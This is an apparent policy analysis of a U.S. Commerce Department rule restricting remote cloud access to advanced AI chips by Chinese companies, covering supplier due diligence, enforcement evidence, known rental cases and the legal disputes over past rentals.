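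BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. According to Legal 500, a supplier that relies on this exemption must report the Chinese company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. Systems that generate text, images or other content don't qualify. An officer looking at a rack can't tell which kind of system is running, and a customer could replace one with the other within hours.

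### What suppliers have to find out

BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes under the rule that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping the chips.

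This presumption could be the most useful part of the rule for BIS. A data centre in Malaysia can refuse to admit an American officer, but it would find it harder to refuse its chip supplier. The supplier's file may also be in California, where BIS can subpoena it and doesn't need anyone's permission to visit.

However, the file will often be only as accurate as what customers told the data centre. A Chinese company can rent through a new firm in Singapore with a local director, and the form will then show a Singaporean customer. The pressure also fades once a data centre has all the chips it wants.

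National Law Review explains that chips already installed can also need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them to supply forbidden computing. But an operator who ignores the supplier's written warning about this has no reason to tell the supplier about the new use.

### What would an officer need to see?

An officer would have to follow the chips to an account, the account to a contract, and the contract to whoever owns the customer and benefits from the work. This is the main evidence:

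| Evidence | What it can show | Can BIS demand it? | In a registry of holdings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership records and customer checks | Who owns or controls each customer | Yes, from the supplier | Only for the chips' owner |
| Customer contracts | How many chips a customer may use, and for what | Yes, if the EAR or a licence requires the operator to keep them | No |
| Bills and payments | Who pays, and roughly for how much | Same as contracts | No |
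| Usage logs | Which account used which chips, and when | Most clearly if a licence condition requires them | No |
| Capacity of the site | The most it could rent out | Partly, through licence applications and monthly reports | Yes |

BIS has a reasonable claim to see the contract behind a forbidden rental, because it treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the EAR require records of transfers. It has a weaker claim to the contracts of customers who seem to have no connection with China, which an officer would need to read to find a disguised Chinese customer.

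BIS could solve this with licence conditions modelled on the January 2026 policy for sales to China. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that exporters must give BIS detailed lists of remote users if the chips will provide rented computing. BIS could ask a data centre in Johor for a similar list and the right to inspect its logs and bills.

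The officer could then compare the records with each other. The Johor site's 2,112 chips provide about 1.54 million chip-hours a month. If the logs show that the chips were busy 90 percent of the time, somebody used 1.39 million of those hours. If the bills account for only 900,000, the other 490,000 are unexplained, equivalent to about 670 chips running all month. The operator may have used those hours for its own projects or given them away as free trials, but it should be able to show that.

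To keep the check practical, the officer could choose a sample of ten running chips, ask which accounts are using them, and request each account's contract, latest bill and ownership record. The records could still be false, since the operator controls the logs and a shell company can pay its bills on time. Remote tests of the chips wouldn't help much either. Yonadav Shavit's proposed method could show that chips took part in a large training run, but not who the run was for.

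A registry can't identify the tenants, but BIS can use it to decide which sites to check first. A site with 300 H100s and no linked sites can't exceed the limit, so BIS can check its customer list later. BIS would also need a site's total capacity to calculate what share of it a Chinese customer uses, which matters for rentals before November 2026.

### Which Chinese companies have rented chips abroad?

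The clearest public example is Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for possible diversion. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the company provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a government statement in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Officials made an "on-site, in-person" end-use check at the company in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive. A criminal investigation followed in 2025. Officials also asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list by June 2025. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

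There is less evidence about other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot was apparently trying to rent computing in Europe, and mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance prefer to train models in Southeast Asia to avoid the restrictions. It gives no chip counts for any of them. Chinese companies almost certainly rented American chips abroad, but the public record doesn't show how many.

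### Was it lawful?

Most of these rentals were probably lawful when they happened. BIS advised in 2009 that cloud computing was outside the EAR and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

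An October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" based in China. BIS now argues that the rule has always covered chips bought directly or indirectly on behalf of a Chinese company, and chips in a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

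If the Johor data centre's 2,112 chips were all H100s, its position would depend on how many it rented to a Chinese company:

| Chips rented | Share of the site | Aggregate TPP | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24% | 7.9 million | Probably lawful | Below the new limit |
| 900 | 43% | 14.2 million | Probably lawful | Needs a licence |
| 1,500 | 71% | 23.7 million | Disputed | Needs a licence |

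BIS has a fair argument when a Chinese company arranges the purchase of the chips and a local firm only holds them, because those chips are "for" the Chinese company. The argument about renting more than half is harder to accept, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing and BIS's earlier advice suggested the opposite.

Events in Washington since then also suggest that few people there read the rule as BIS now does. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that physical export controls did not cover remote access. He introduced the Remote Access Security Act to change this, and BIS supported it. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but the Senate has not.

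### Objections and replies

National Law Review mocks BIS's claim about 2023 as the discovery of a ban that had supposedly been there all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable". BIS replies in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the new control is a "logical extension" of the old one, since a Chinese company that isn't allowed to receive the chips shouldn't be able to use large numbers of them remotely. That is a good reason to have a rule from now on, but not to punish a company that relied on BIS's published advice.

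WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance without a licence was more than twice as high. BIS replies that computing on this scale could support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. That is plausible for the specialised models that CNAS warned about, but not for training a leading general-purpose model. BIS will probably have to raise the limit as chips improve, just as the government raised its speed limits for computers.

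Companies also have to investigate their customers' customers, and American cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign data centres. BIS says the ownership checks are necessary because Chinese companies could otherwise avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". This seems right, although the checks will be expensive for small suppliers, and data centres with no Chinese customers will bear much of the cost.

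Some details of the rule are unclear. Data centres that already provided "significant" computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. Katten adds that the introduction to the rule seems to require a licence after 90 days even for recommender systems, which the rule itself exempts. BIS can fix these problems after the comment period.

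Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has started to require its partners to provide 51 percent of their services to customers outside China. A data centre that met this condition would comply with BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, but might still exceed the new limit. The Johor site could meet Nvidia's condition while renting 1,034 H100s to Chinese companies, 277 more than it may provide without a licence.
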